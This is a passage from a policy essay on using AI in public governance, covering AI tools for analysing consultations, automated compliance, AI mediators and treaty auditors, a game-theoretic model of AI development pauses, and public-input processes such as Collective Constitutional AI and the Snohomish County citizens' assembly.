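One obstacle is that forecasts about policy can be hard to score. *ForecastGym* used questions with clear outcomes that closed within 14 days, but a regulator may want to know whether a rule will reduce harm over five years. Someone first has to define harm precisely enough to score the answer. Policy questions also often depend on a choice. If officials ask how many incidents there would be with and without a new rule, they can check only the forecast for the option they choose.

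Even an accurate forecast may not change a decision. Suppose a ministry can order security inspections of AI companies for €10 million, and that these would prevent a theft that would cost €100 million. The inspections are worthwhile if the chance of a theft is above 10 percent. A forecast that raises the ministry's estimate from 5 to 15 percent would change its decision, but one that raises it from 30 to 50 percent would not, because the ministry should already have ordered the inspections. The ministry should therefore spend its forecasting budget on questions where its current estimate is close to the threshold for acting.

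The ministry could also test whether the forecasts change its decisions. For each decision, officials would write down what they intended to do and how likely they thought the main risk was. They would then see an AI forecast in a randomly chosen half of the cases, and record their final choice in every case. If they changed their minds no more often with the forecast than without it, the ministry would know that the forecasts weren't affecting its decisions, even if their Brier scores were good.

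## Using AI to help regulators and negotiators keep pace

A ministry that decides to act on a forecast still has to write a rule, consult the public, get companies to comply and sometimes reach agreement with other countries. Governments already use AI to read public comments. Software that helps companies comply with AI rules exists but isn't reliable yet. AI systems that negotiate or verify agreements between rival states are still proposals.

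### How officials sort comments with AI

The UK government runs about 600 public consultations a year, and some receive more than 100,000 responses. Its Incubator for AI, a team that builds software for the civil service, developed a tool called Consult to analyse them. The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) describes three stages:

1. Consult looks for common themes in all the responses to a question and lists them.
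2. The officials running the consultation edit the list. They can add, reword or remove themes.
3. A language model reads each response and assigns it one or more themes from the final list.

A dashboard then shows officials how often each theme came up and lets them open the original responses.

People doing this work without AI usually draw up the list of themes from a sample of responses. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) mentions guidance to read 100 to 200. In the earlier example, forty of ten thousand comments came from hospital interpreters. A random sample of 200 would include at least one of their complaints only about 55 percent of the time, so a tool that reads every comment has an advantage.

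An AI tool may still not identify the interpreters' complaints as a theme. The Department for Transport's tool, which has analysed 200,000 responses, looks specifically for rare themes. In a test, it found about 75 percent of the themes that analysts had found without AI. Officials therefore read a random sample of responses themselves to catch what the tool has missed. This works well for common themes, but they would have to read about 720 comments to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one interpreter's complaint.

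The department estimates that the tool saves 50 to 70 percent of the cost and time of responding to a medium-sized consultation.

### Does Consult agree with human reviewers?

The Incubator for AI tested Consult on a consultation about disability benefits, and 125 people reviewed the tool's work on 87,738 responses. The Incubator measured agreement with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the tool misses a theme or adds a wrong one. Agreement was 0.816 between Consult and a reviewer, and 0.710 between two reviewers. The Incubator concluded that Consult was at least as good as a human process.

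This comparison favours Consult, because reviewers saw its answer first and only had to correct it. Suppose Consult assigns themes A and B to a comment. One reviewer adds C and another adds D. Consult scores 0.8 against each reviewer, but the reviewers score 0.67 against each other because they made different changes. Consult appears to do better than people even though both reviewers thought it had missed something. The two published scores also come from different rounds of the test, and experts gave more feedback on the themes between those rounds.

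The Department for Transport's results suggest that seeing an AI's answer first can make people more likely to agree with it. The department's tool scored 0.75 against people who had worked independently and 0.93 against people who had corrected the tool's own answers. The two tests used different questions, which may explain some of the difference, but 0.75 is the better guide to how often an independent reader would agree with the tool.

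Consult did worse at first on responses that came through a campaign website. It scored 0.46 and 0.42 against two sets of reviewers, who scored 0.48 against each other. In a later round with one reviewer per response, its score rose to 0.86. Better themes or less careful checking could explain the increase.

Rare objections are a bigger concern for a regulator. Reviewers added almost three times as many themes to responses as they removed, so Consult misses a point more often than it invents one. They also marked 4.5 percent of responses as making a point that wasn't on the list. The Incubator for AI reasonably takes this as a sign that the list included all the common themes. But the interpreters wrote only 0.4 percent of the comments in the example, so all forty could be among that 4.5 percent. Another check of whether Consult's errors changed the ranking of themes excluded any theme that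 appeared in fewer than 5 percent of responses.

Consult could not choose "none of the above", as the reviewers could. If it could, officials could read the comments it marked that way themselves. At 4.5 percent, that would be about 450 comments out of ten thousand, or roughly a day's work.

Consult's scores have risen since an earlier test on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures. *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* reports that Consult scored 0.76 in that test and that reviewers left 60 percent of its answers unchanged. In the benefits consultation, reviewers left 73 percent unchanged. Better AI might explain the improvement, but so could differences in the subject or the reviewers.

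### Canada's consultation on AI policy

Canada has used AI to read comments on AI policy. In October 2025 its industry department, ISED, asked the public what the next national AI strategy should contain. ISED's *Engagements on Canada’s Next AI Strategy* (2026) reports that more than 11,300 people and organisations sent 64,600 responses to 26 questions. Language models from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which all have an interest in the strategy, sorted the responses into themes. Staff checked the results at several stages and required the system to categorise at least 90 percent of responses correctly. ISED used the same approach on 32 reports from an expert task force, and copied or paraphrased some of the models' text in its public summary.

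The Government of Canada had already used Microsoft Copilot to help compile online comments in 2024, according to its *Consultations on the AI Strategy for the Federal Public Service*.

ISED credits AI with producing the summary months faster than traditional methods would have. The strategy still came out late, on 4 June 2026, seven months after the consultation closed. The minister's office had planned to release it by the end of 2025, according to BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada’s AI consultation*. Something else evidently delayed it longer than reading the comments did. *PM Carney government’s AI strategy pledges thousands of jobs, lacks safety details* (Ha, 2026) described the strategy as focused on jobs, sovereignty and wider use of AI.

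### What a summary leaves out

ISED also published the experts' reports, so outsiders could check the summary against them. Geist (2026) did this in *An Illusion of Consensus* with the help of two AI chatbots. He found that some experts wanted the government to regulate quickly, while others warned that broad rules would slow the use of AI and put Canadian companies at a disadvantage. The summary presented trust as a goal everyone shared and left out most of this disagreement.

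The summary also left out how many people held each view. BetaKit searched the public responses for keywords and found language about economic benefits in 35.6 percent of them and about harms in 34.6 percent. Keywords are a crude measure, since someone who writes "ethics" may be complaining that people talk about it too much. But the count gave readers a rough idea of how common each theme was.

It isn't clear whether the models or the officials smoothed over the disagreements. ISED could answer this by publishing the models' output next to the final text. Geist suspects that the government didn't want to hear the experts' advice.

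In Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem*, Beth Noveck makes the more general criticism that every summary determines what an institution knows, because officials can't read everything, so they act on what the summary includes. She wants AI summaries to be faithful to what people said, preserve disagreement, and connect clearly to decisions. She also wants readers to be able to trace claims back to the evidence, and the people represented to be able to contest the summaries.

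Some of this is easy to add to existing tools. Consult already lets officials open the responses behind a theme, and a regulator could give the public the same links. To show where commenters disagree, the regulator could also publish how many comments support and oppose each proposal, along with the best argument from each side.

A right to contest would take more work. The regulator could show all commenters how it had classified their comments and let them object before it made a decision. An interpreter might find her comment under "cost of testing" instead of "languages other than English". If 2 percent of ten thousand people objected, officials would have 200 comments to reread. As on Habermolt, few people may check, so the regulator should also ask a random sample of commenters whether their comments were classified correctly.

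The feedback loop depends most on connecting comments to decisions. A regulator could list each change it made to a draft because of the comments and explain why it rejected the other main requests. Without such a list, even an accurate summary of the comments might have no effect on the rule. These remedies all assume that real people wrote the comments, which AI makes harder to verify.

### Making compliance cheap

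Complying with regulations costs companies money, which is a common argument against regulating AI early. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) argue in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* that future AI systems will be able to do many compliance tasks cheaply and without supervision. In a shorter article, *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?*, they suggest that AI could help companies maintain cybersecurity, run safety tests and write transparency reports.

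One proposal is for legislators to pass some rules now that would take effect only once AI tools could reliably do the compliance work. Progress in AI would then bring those rules into force without further legislation, which is close to what supporters of the feedback loop want.

Suppose a rule requires companies to test their models every quarter in languages other than English. In this invented example, the tests would prevent €40,000 of harm. They would cost €60,000 a year per company if staff ran them, or €15,000 with an AI tool and some human checking.

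| Who does the testing | Annual cost | Harm prevented | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | €60,000 | €40,000 | −€20,000 |
| AI tool that prevents 90% as much harm | €15,000 | €36,000 | €21,000 |
| AI tool that prevents 30% as much harm | €15,000 | €12,000 | −€3,000 |

The rule isn't worth its cost today but would be with a good tool. The last row shows why the law should set a standard for accuracy as well as cost. A cheap tool also helps small companies most. For a start-up with €1 million in revenue, the cost falls from 6 to 1.5 percent of revenue, while either amount would be negligible for a company with €1 billion.

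Waiting makes sense only for rules that aren't yet worth their cost. If the tests prevented €100,000 of harm, the rule would already have a net benefit of €40,000 a year per company, and legislators should bring it into force immediately. Automation also can't remove every cost. If a test shows that a model is dangerous, the company loses money by holding the model back, however cheap the test was.

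Another weakness is that companies opposed to a duty have little reason to build the tool that would activate it. Legislators could set a date when the duty takes effect even without a tool, or they could fund an independent one. They would also have to decide who judges whether a tool is good enough, since its supplier would want it approved and some of the companies would oppose that.

Current tools are far from meeting that standard. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) examined 12 public tools that help developers work out what the EU's AI law requires. The tools were useful for getting started, but they often oversimplified the law and gave vague advice, and a poor tool could leave a developer wrongly confident. In *ComplianceAtlas*, Driouich, Cao and colleagues (2026) describe a more ambitious prototype in which one AI agent looks for gaps, such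 as missing logs or weak human oversight, and another ranks possible fixes. They tested it on only nine AI systems and expect people to stay involved.

O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that nobody knows when automated compliance will arrive or how fast compliance costs will fall before then. For now, governments have to weigh the risk of regulating too early against the risk of regulating too late.

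### AI mediators

Rules in one country may not be enough if companies or governments elsewhere keep racing. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* proposes tools that could help rivals reach agreements. In its design for automated negotiation, each side has an AI delegate that learns what that side wants and consults it about important choices. The delegates talk to a neutral AI mediator, which can hear confidential information from both sides without passing it on. The mediator looks for a deal that both sides would like and sends it to them for approval.

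AI's main advantage in negotiations would be the number of deals it could consider. If two states have ten issues to settle and four options for each, there are more than a million possible packages. One state might accept strict limits on training new models if inspectors stay out of its military sites, while the other cares more about the limits than about inspecting those sites. Human negotiators can find such trades, but they can't compare every package, and they may be afraid to reveal what they would give up.

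The states would still have reasons to lie to the mediator. Suppose one state would accept up to 12 inspections a year and the other would settle for as few as 8. Any number from 8 to 12 would suit both. But if the first claims it can't accept more than 7 and the second insists on at least 10, the mediator will find no deal. Forethought notes that no mediator can remove this incentive completely without giving up many good deals, though a good design might make lying rarely worthwhile.

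People can already experiment with AI negotiation, but the security that high-stakes talks would need doesn't exist yet. Forethought suggests starting with small matters, such as office temperature. It also warns that better coordination could help people do harm. For example, two AI companies could use a confidential mediator to agree on safety tests, but they could also use one to fix prices. One safeguard would be to send every agreement between competitors to a competition authority.

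### Inspecting secrets without revealing them

An agreement also needs a way to check that each side is keeping it. This is difficult with AI because inspectors might have to see training records that reveal trade or military secrets. Forethought proposes using an AI auditor instead. The two sides would agree on its questions, such as whether any training run had exceeded a limit. The auditor would examine one side's data, request anything that seemed to be missing, and give both sides a report with its answers and an assessment of whether it had seen everything it needed. The operator would then delete the data.

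The inspected side would have to be sure that the auditor couldn't leak its secrets, and the other side that nobody had tampered with the auditor or given it fake records. Forethought considers this one of its hardest designs and suggests trying it first on financial and legal audits. It also proposes building auditors that try to detect whether they are in a fake environment.

A treaty auditor would have to be extremely reliable. If it had a 1 percent chance of making a false accusation each month, the chance of at least one false accusation over three years would be about 30 percent. Human inspectors could investigate each accusation before either government responded, but that would take time, which may be short under an agreement on AI.

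### Why an agreement may have limited time

The economist Li Gan models this problem in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026). In the model, two countries, one six months ahead of the other, agree to stop developing more capable AI for three years. Both continue safety research and keep adding computing power, which doubles every six months. A country that secretly restarts development late in the pause can therefore advance much faster than one that restarts at the beginning.

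At the start of the pause, the country that is behind would need 12 months to catch up with its paused rival. This is twice its original lag, because Gan assumes that the country behind makes most of its progress by learning from the leader, which gets harder as the gap closes. After two years, it would need only 5.74 months, although the gap between the two countries' models hasn't changed. The leader would then have less than half as long to notice and respond.

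Gan then works out how much monitoring is needed to make cheating unattractive. Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the agreement, 3.2 if it cheats and the other side doesn't find out in time, and 1.0 if both race. If p is the chance that the other side finds out in time, cheating doesn't pay when

p × 1.0 + (1 − p) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5

so p has to be at least 0.32. As the time available shrinks, monitoring has to become more intensive to keep p at that level, and it costs more. But each country gains only 1.5 from cooperating instead of racing, so it won't pay more than that.

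| Months into the pause | Months needed to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring | Worth paying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | No |

The cost reaches 1.5 after 18.9 months, when catching up would take 6.89 months. The date depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Change to the model | Last month in which the agreement can work |
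|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never works |
| Both countries do equal safety research and verify it | 25.5 |
| Countries need two months to respond to cheating | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The country behind has as much computing power as the leader | Never works |

An AI auditor that halved the cost of monitoring would therefore make the agreement last almost 13 months longer. After month 31.8, too little of the pause would remain for a cheater to catch up before development restarted. But faster detection would help less if governments were slow to act on it. If they took two months to respond, the agreement would last only until month 25.4, even with the cheaper auditor.

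Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs as illustrations, so 18.9 months isn't a forecast. He also assumes that monitoring never produces a false accusation. He treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss, even though the original leader in his simulation would still reach the most advanced level first after restarting. With the much higher risks of catastrophe from the scenario on which he based the model, the agreement works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before that, racing is so dangerous that a threat to restart isn't believable.

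The model's basic mechanism is more convincing than its dates. If computing power keeps growing, a pause becomes easier to break, and monitoring that was adequate at the start may later fall short. Negotiators could plan for this by requiring faster detection each year. They could also limit the growth of computing power, which would keep the catch-up time constant in the model but would need its own inspections.

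In the model, the minimum level of monitoring needed to deter cheating would still let a country that cheated anyway succeed 68 percent of the time. A government that found this unacceptable would have to pay for more monitoring, and the agreement would stop being worthwhile sooner.

### Governments and AI companies adopt AI at different speeds

Governments can get new models faster than they can change how departments work. GPT-5 nano, one of the models Canada used, had been available for less than two months when the consultation opened. The UK's Department for Transport published research on public attitudes to such tools in 2023 and an evaluation of the first version of its own tool in 2025. By August 2025 the Incubator for AI had evaluated Consult on three live consultations or calls for evidence, out of the hundreds the government runs each year.

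AI companies can use a new model in their own work before anyone else has it, and they profit directly if it makes development faster. METR found that AI has already sped up Anthropic's main work. There is no comparable evidence that AI has sped up rule-making, and Canada's late strategy is a reason to doubt that it has. The evidence suggests that companies are well ahead, but the size of the gap is unclear because nobody seems to have measured companies and rule-makers in the same way, for example by counting the months between a model's release and its routine use in an organisation's main work.

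Some of the delay is justified, because a department that overlooks a group's objection may never find out. But departments could avoid starting each evaluation from scratch by keeping a set of old consultations that people had analysed without AI, and testing each new model on it within days of release. The 11 questions from the Department for Transport's independent test would be a good start.

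Diplomacy will probably take longer still. Forethought expects businesses to adopt negotiation tools first, because they can profit from them. It wants governments and charities to fund uses that the market neglects. In contract disputes, it suggests having an AI arbitrator decide the case alongside the human arbitrator, with the AI's decision having no legal effect. Diplomats could do the same with an AI mediator during real talks, and compare its proposals with the agreement they sign.

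## Turning public input into rules for AI

The third link in the loop works only if someone with authority over AI acts on what the public wants. Officials can ignore the results, whether the result is an AI mediator's proposal to a diplomat or a set of public comments that a language model has sorted perfectly for a ministry.

Institutions differ in how far they commit to acting on public input. If the input is only advisory, the institution can disregard it without explanation. If the institution has a duty to respond, it must state which proposals it accepts and give reasons for rejecting the rest. If the input is binding, the public's decision takes effect even if the institution disagrees. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a more detailed scale, the Democracy Levels Framework, which runs from minimal consultation to substantive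 collective control.

### How public votes became training rules

In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project trained a language model on principles that members of the public had helped write. They used Constitutional AI, a method in which developers give a model a list of principles, called a constitution. During training, the model produces pairs of answers, an AI model picks the one that better fits a principle, and the model becomes more likely to give answers of that kind.

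Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe how they got from public opinion to a trained model:

1. They recruited 1,002 US adults who resembled the population in age, gender, income and region. They screened out people who were unfamiliar with generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data.
2. Participants used Polis to vote on statements about how a chatbot should behave. After 30 votes they could add their own. They cast 38,252 votes and wrote 1,127 statements.
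3. The researchers removed duplicates and statements that were nonsensical, hateful or off the subject, which left 275.
4. They ranked these by bridging and worked down the list until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution.
5. They merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".
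6. They trained one model on the public's constitution and an otherwise identical model on Anthropic's.

Polis found two opinion groups, and the lowest bridging score that made the list was 0.723. A statement equally popular in both groups needed agreement from about 85 percent of each to make the list. *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, a 2026 article on law and AI, objects that the process still involves a kind of majority rule. Bridging is stricter than a majority vote, but because there were only two groups, a minority such as wheelchair users had no veto of its own.

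The researchers also limited what the public could decide. They removed the statement "The AI should report illegal activity" because a constitution can't give a model the means to report anything. That was reasonable, but it shows that participants could influence only how the model answers. Bachmann and colleagues list decisions earlier in development in which the public could have a say, such as what data to train on and whether to build a system for a given purpose.

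About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on making answers accessible, including to people with disabilities. It also tended to describe what the model should do, while Anthropic's included more about what the model should avoid.

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language | 72.3% | 72.4% |
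| School mathematics | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness rating | 6 ± 9 | 8 ± 9 |
| Harmlessness rating | 0 ± 9 | 22 ± 9 |

The ratings work like those in chess, so a lead of 22 points means people would prefer Anthropic's version in about 53 percent of comparisons. The difference was only just statistically significant. On a test of social stereotypes, the public's model was less biased in all nine categories, with a comparatively large improvement on disability. The models also differed in which questions they would answer. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was a hoax, for example, the public's model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other model refused to answer.

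Letting the public write the principles therefore did little to reduce the model's performance. But Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how closely the model followed those principles, and *C3AI* (2025) pointed out that nobody had yet investigated how far such models follow a specific principle. Evaluators could test this by taking principles that appear in only one of the constitutions, writing questions on which those principles should change the answer, and asking people who don't know which model is which to judge the results. The researchers also left the model to settle conflicts between principles, such as being as helpful as possible and giving only information it is sure of. The public therefore had no say in how such conflicts were resolved, even though much of a constitution's practical meaning depends on this.

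The model was an experiment, and Anthropic did not have to use the results in its products. But when it released Claude 3 in March 2024, it announced that it had added a principle from this research, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution.

### OpenAI's public surveys

OpenAI began in 2023 by giving ten teams $100,000 each to experiment with democratic ways of deciding how AI should behave. The grants paid for new methods without committing the company to any result. OpenAI then ran pilot studies with about 1,000 people. Its *Sharing the latest Model Spec* presents these studies as preparation for much broader public input. The Model Spec is the company's public description of how its models should behave.

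OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a first attempt to incorporate public preferences into the Spec. Around 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects. For each prompt, they ranked four possible answers and explained their choice. OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same answers according to the Spec and compared the two rankings, rather than asking participants to comment on the Spec itself.

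People agreed with the model about 80 percent of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80 percent figure is less impressive than it looks. If OpenAI compared answers two at a time, random rankings would agree with people's half the time. The ranking model had also learned from human preferences in earlier training, as OpenAI acknowledges, so it might have agreed with people even without the Spec. OpenAI could check this by having the model rank the answers again without the Spec.

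OpenAI tried two ways of turning disagreements into proposals. In one, an AI model looked for patterns, drafted changes to the Spec and kept those that brought the ranking model into closer agreement with the participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted the changes, and an AI model checked whether people's written reasons supported them. The automated method missed that participants would want the model to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent. The researcher noticed this, but a researcher can't read the responses of a million people.

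OpenAI's internal reviewers then adopted some proposals, postponed others, and rejected the rest on principle or because they weren't feasible. Some proposals only clarified the wording of rules that participants already agreed with, while others would have changed a principle. OpenAI warned that it was less likely to change rules near the top of the Spec's hierarchy, which gave the public less influence over the most important rules.

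OpenAI's reasons for holding back concern political persuasion and erotica in particular. Someone who likes one political message written for a particular reader may not be thinking about a campaign that sends out millions of them. People who approved of erotica did so without weighing children's safety or the risk of emotional dependence. These are good reasons not to treat a ranking of answers as a vote on policy, and also to explain the risks to participants and ask again, as a citizens' assembly would. OpenAI didn't ask participants whether its final proposals matched what they had meant.

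In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI describes collective alignment as a way to help keep humanity in control of how people use AI and how AI behaves. But as long as the company can decline any proposal, the public only advises it. OpenAI reorganised the Spec in October 2026, and it is unclear whether public input shaped the new version or how many of the 2025 changes survived. Outsiders could check this if the company published the source of each change with every new version.

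The Collective Intelligence Project's Global Dialogues don't depend on a single company. The project regularly asks people in dozens of countries what they hope for and fear from AI, and publishes the answers for developers and governments to use, though none of them has to respond. The best evidence that the dialogues have an effect would be a company or regulator naming a rule it changed because of one, but such evidence is scarce.

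### A county asks its residents

Public bodies can go further than companies because they can turn a recommendation into law. The council of Snohomish County, Washington, which has more than 870,000 residents, voted 3–1 to hold a citizens' assembly, according to The Herald's *Help the county write rules for AI’s robots* (2026). The county chose its own use of AI as the subject after journalists revealed that city employees in the state were using ChatGPT to answer residents' emails and draft policy.

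Forty residents were selected for the assembly, and the organisers and some later accounts, such as New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, give that as its size. *A New Way to Hear from the Public*, an article written with the support of a company that serves local governments, reports that 32 people came on the first day and 29 took part in the final recommendations. The organiser, Civic Genius, mailed 15,000 invitations and paid each participant $500 for about 40 hours of work over three weekends in May and June 2026.

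Members heard from experts, acted out situations such as a call to an unhelpful AI emergency line, and drafted recommendations in small groups. A recommendation needed 80 percent support to pass, and 35 of more than 50 did. The approved recommendations include having humans make all final decisions, telling residents when they are dealing with AI, and creating an oversight board of experts, residents and county employees.

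The missing members may have mattered for one proposal, which would have told the county to use AI to help employees, not to replace whole departments or types of job. KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) reports that it failed with 79 percent of the vote. If all 29 people voted, that is 23 votes, one short of passing.

The assembly doesn't appear to have used AI to deliberate. KNKX describes human facilitators, sticky notes and anonymous voting by phone, and the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* mentions only a software tool for drawing a representative sample. The case is therefore evidence about how a government treats public recommendations, but not about whether AI tools improve them.

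Some members thought the organisers had set the question too narrowly. They wanted more time on the environmental effects of data centres, but facilitators kept returning to what the county controls. A few members wrote environmental recommendations on their own time, and the facilitators eventually agreed to add them as an appendix. The county executive also wanted to protect the assembly's independence, so members couldn't hear from or question the county employees they were writing rules for.

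Richmond (2026) reported in *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI* that members presented their report on 8 July and the council formally recognised their work, which doesn't itself change how the county uses AI. The Herald had written that the council was expected to say which proposals it would adopt and why it wouldn't adopt the others. In *Citizens work together to come up with their county's AI policies*, council member Jared Mead told Sanford (2026) that the council probably couldn't adopt every proposal, but that he would be disappointed if it just filed them away.

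If the council adopts the rules, they will bind the county rather than AI companies, but they could still affect companies through contracts. The county already uses an AI tool that helps emergency operators decide what to ask callers. The assembly wants such systems audited regularly, at a frequency that depends on the risk. A supplier that refused an audit could lose the county as a customer. One county has little influence over a large AI developer, but many governments using the same contract terms would have more.

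### A global assembly on the pace of AI

A county can't decide how fast companies develop the most capable models. In September 2026 the political scientist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, proposed a citizens' assembly to decide this. The assembly would represent the diversity of humanity and be independent of AI companies and national governments.

*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, by Landemore and Tang, starts from a game called the stag hunt. Several hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts. If any of them leaves to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal, the stag escapes. Every hunter prefers the stag, but one who doesn't trust the others to stay will go after the hare. In Landemore and Tang's analogy, the stag is a slowdown long enough to make AI safe, and the hare is the temporary lead that one company or country gets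 by racing.

The more rivals a company has, the more it must trust each one before slowing down makes sense. Suppose, for illustration, that a shared slowdown is worth 10 to a company, racing is worth 6, and slowing down while anyone else races is worth nothing. The company should slow down only if it thinks the chance that everyone else will do so is above 60 percent. If it has one rival that it trusts 90 percent, it should slow down. With five such rivals, the chance that all of them slow down is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent if they decide independently, so it should race. If it trusts each of the five 95 percent, the chance rises to 77 percent, and it should slow down.

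Landemore and Tang conclude that the parties need assurance more than coercion. This requires verification and a witness everyone believes. They doubt that evaluators hired by the companies can provide that assurance, especially if those evaluators apply the companies' own safety limits. A government won't trust these evaluators to report on a foreign rival.

The argument depends on whether the race is a stag hunt. In Gan's model of a pause, a country would rather cheat, no matter how much it trusts its rival, unless the rival is likely to find out. Public agreement wouldn't reveal a secret training run, so an assembly would help with trust and legitimacy but would still need inspectors.

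An assembly that no government controls also has no courts or police to enforce its decisions. A decision would bind a company only if governments wrote it into law or the company had agreed in advance to follow it.

In Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore writes that, with a few years available, she would choose face-to-face deliberation in as many countries as possible, leading up to a global assembly. She fears there may be less time than that. Noema's *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It's Too Late* describes a faster option, in which the companies' best models would ask hundreds of millions of people the same questions within a week. That would come close to the feedback loop, but the companies would be running a consultation on their own regulation, and quick answers from many people are not the same as careful discussion.

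An assembly could also help with emergencies without having to react as quickly as AI develops. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests that citizens set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, and judge afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately.

### A citizens' track at the United Nations

Another campaign, Citizens' Track on AI, wants to bring the public into an existing forum, the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly set up the Dialogue in August 2025 for countries to discuss AI and try to reach shared positions. The campaign wants community assemblies and global citizen deliberation to be central to it. Its supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute (a research body) and groups from India, Uganda and Latin America. In July 2026 the campaign published recommendations for the next Global Dialogue, and in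 September it held workshops to design a toolkit for community assemblies.

*A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, a report posted by the Social Science Research Council, warns in its summary that AI governance without public involvement will lack legitimacy and risk a backlash. The plan is to connect local assemblies to global meetings so that communities influence those meetings and become allies for reform at home.

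Sending a local assembly's conclusions to its own parliament as well may matter more than sending them to the Global Dialogue, because a parliament can pass laws and the Dialogue can only advise governments. In *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, Patel and Wilson (2025) point to an assembly that was already taking shape and would start with climate change. How governments treat it at the climate talks could show whether they respond to such a body before anyone relies on one for AI.

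### Where each case falls on the scale

| Case | Who decides what to do with the input | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | Anthropic | Advice for its products, although the experimental model did use the public's principles |
| OpenAI's collective alignment | OpenAI's internal reviewers | Advice, with some public explanation |
| Global Dialogues | Any company or government that chooses to use them | Advice |
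| Snohomish County | The county council | An expected response, with no penalty if it doesn't come |
| Landemore and Tang's assembly (proposed) | Governments and AI companies | Advice, unless they agree to be bound |
| Citizens' track (proposed) | UN member states | Advice |

Giving a citizens' panel more binding power can have drawbacks. If 29 people chosen by lot make a bad rule and then disband, voters can't remove them as they could a council member. A small group can also misjudge burdens that fall only on other people. These are reasons to leave the final decision with elected bodies, but not with a company's internal reviewers, whom voters can't remove either.

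A council could give an assembly more influence and still keep the final decision by promising that any recommendation with 80 percent support will take effect after six months unless the council votes it down. Members who objected would have to do so publicly, and a recommendation would no longer fail because the council never acted on it. Kornbluh's default rules for agencies that miss their deadlines work the same way.

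A company could make a similar promise for part of its rules. For example, it could let the public decide how its models handle contested political questions, within legal and safety limits that it published beforehand. Participants would then know from the start which decisions they could make.

### Do institutions lack information or power?

All these projects collect information about what people want. A common objection is that institutions usually know enough to act but lack the power or the will. The essay series *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* includes studies of online participation in the United States and Singapore, which warn that unless an institution has committed to act, a platform can attract plenty of activity without giving anyone real influence.

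The race to build more capable AI supports the objection. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for slower development until safety work and independent oversight catch up. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who run competing AI companies, backed the idea but did not help work out the details. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow down together. A survey showing that the public agrees adds little when the people in the race already say this.

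Local government is different because Snohomish's council already had the power to make rules for the county. Mead told Sanford that most elected officials, including himself, had hardly any idea how government was using AI, so better information could lead fairly directly to better rules. The objection is therefore strongest where the stakes are highest, and success in a county is weak evidence that the same approach would work on the companies that build AI.

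Supporters of public deliberation reply that agreement can create political will if enough people see it. A politician may privately favour a rule but believe voters don't. The Snohomish assembly included people who wanted the county to use no AI at all and a software engineer who used it every day. If a group like that reaches 80 percent agreement, both Republicans and Democrats can support the result with less political risk. The two council members who sponsored the assembly came from different parties. Taiwan's 2024 assembly and fraud law may be an example of public agreement creating political will.

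But agreement may not be enough, because politicians also care how strongly people feel. Suppose 70,000 of a legislator's 100,000 voters favour a rule for AI companies, and 2 percent of them would change their vote over it. Of the 30,000 who oppose it, many work in the industry, and 10 percent would change their vote. By supporting the rule, she would gain 1,400 votes and lose 3,000. If a well-publicised assembly raised the share of supporters who would change their vote to 5 percent, she would gain 3,500 votes, more than she would lose. An assembly that few people heard about would not change her incentives, however well it deliberated.

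Organisers could therefore survey the wider public before and after an assembly, asking both what people think and how much the issue would affect their vote. For a global slowdown, the agreement would have to be visible in every country that matters, but a government that controls its press can prevent that.

Snohomish's voting rule suggests a way to test whether an assembly's formal approval influences a council, which might adopt popular proposals simply because it already liked them. Proposals with 79 and 81 percent support are about equally popular, but only those with 81 percent get the assembly's approval. If councils adopted many more of the proposals just above the threshold than just below it, the approval itself would probably be the reason. One county has too few close votes for this test, so organisers would have to use the same threshold in dozens of assemblies and record what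 each government did with every proposal.

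## Taiwan's 2024 assembly and its fraud law

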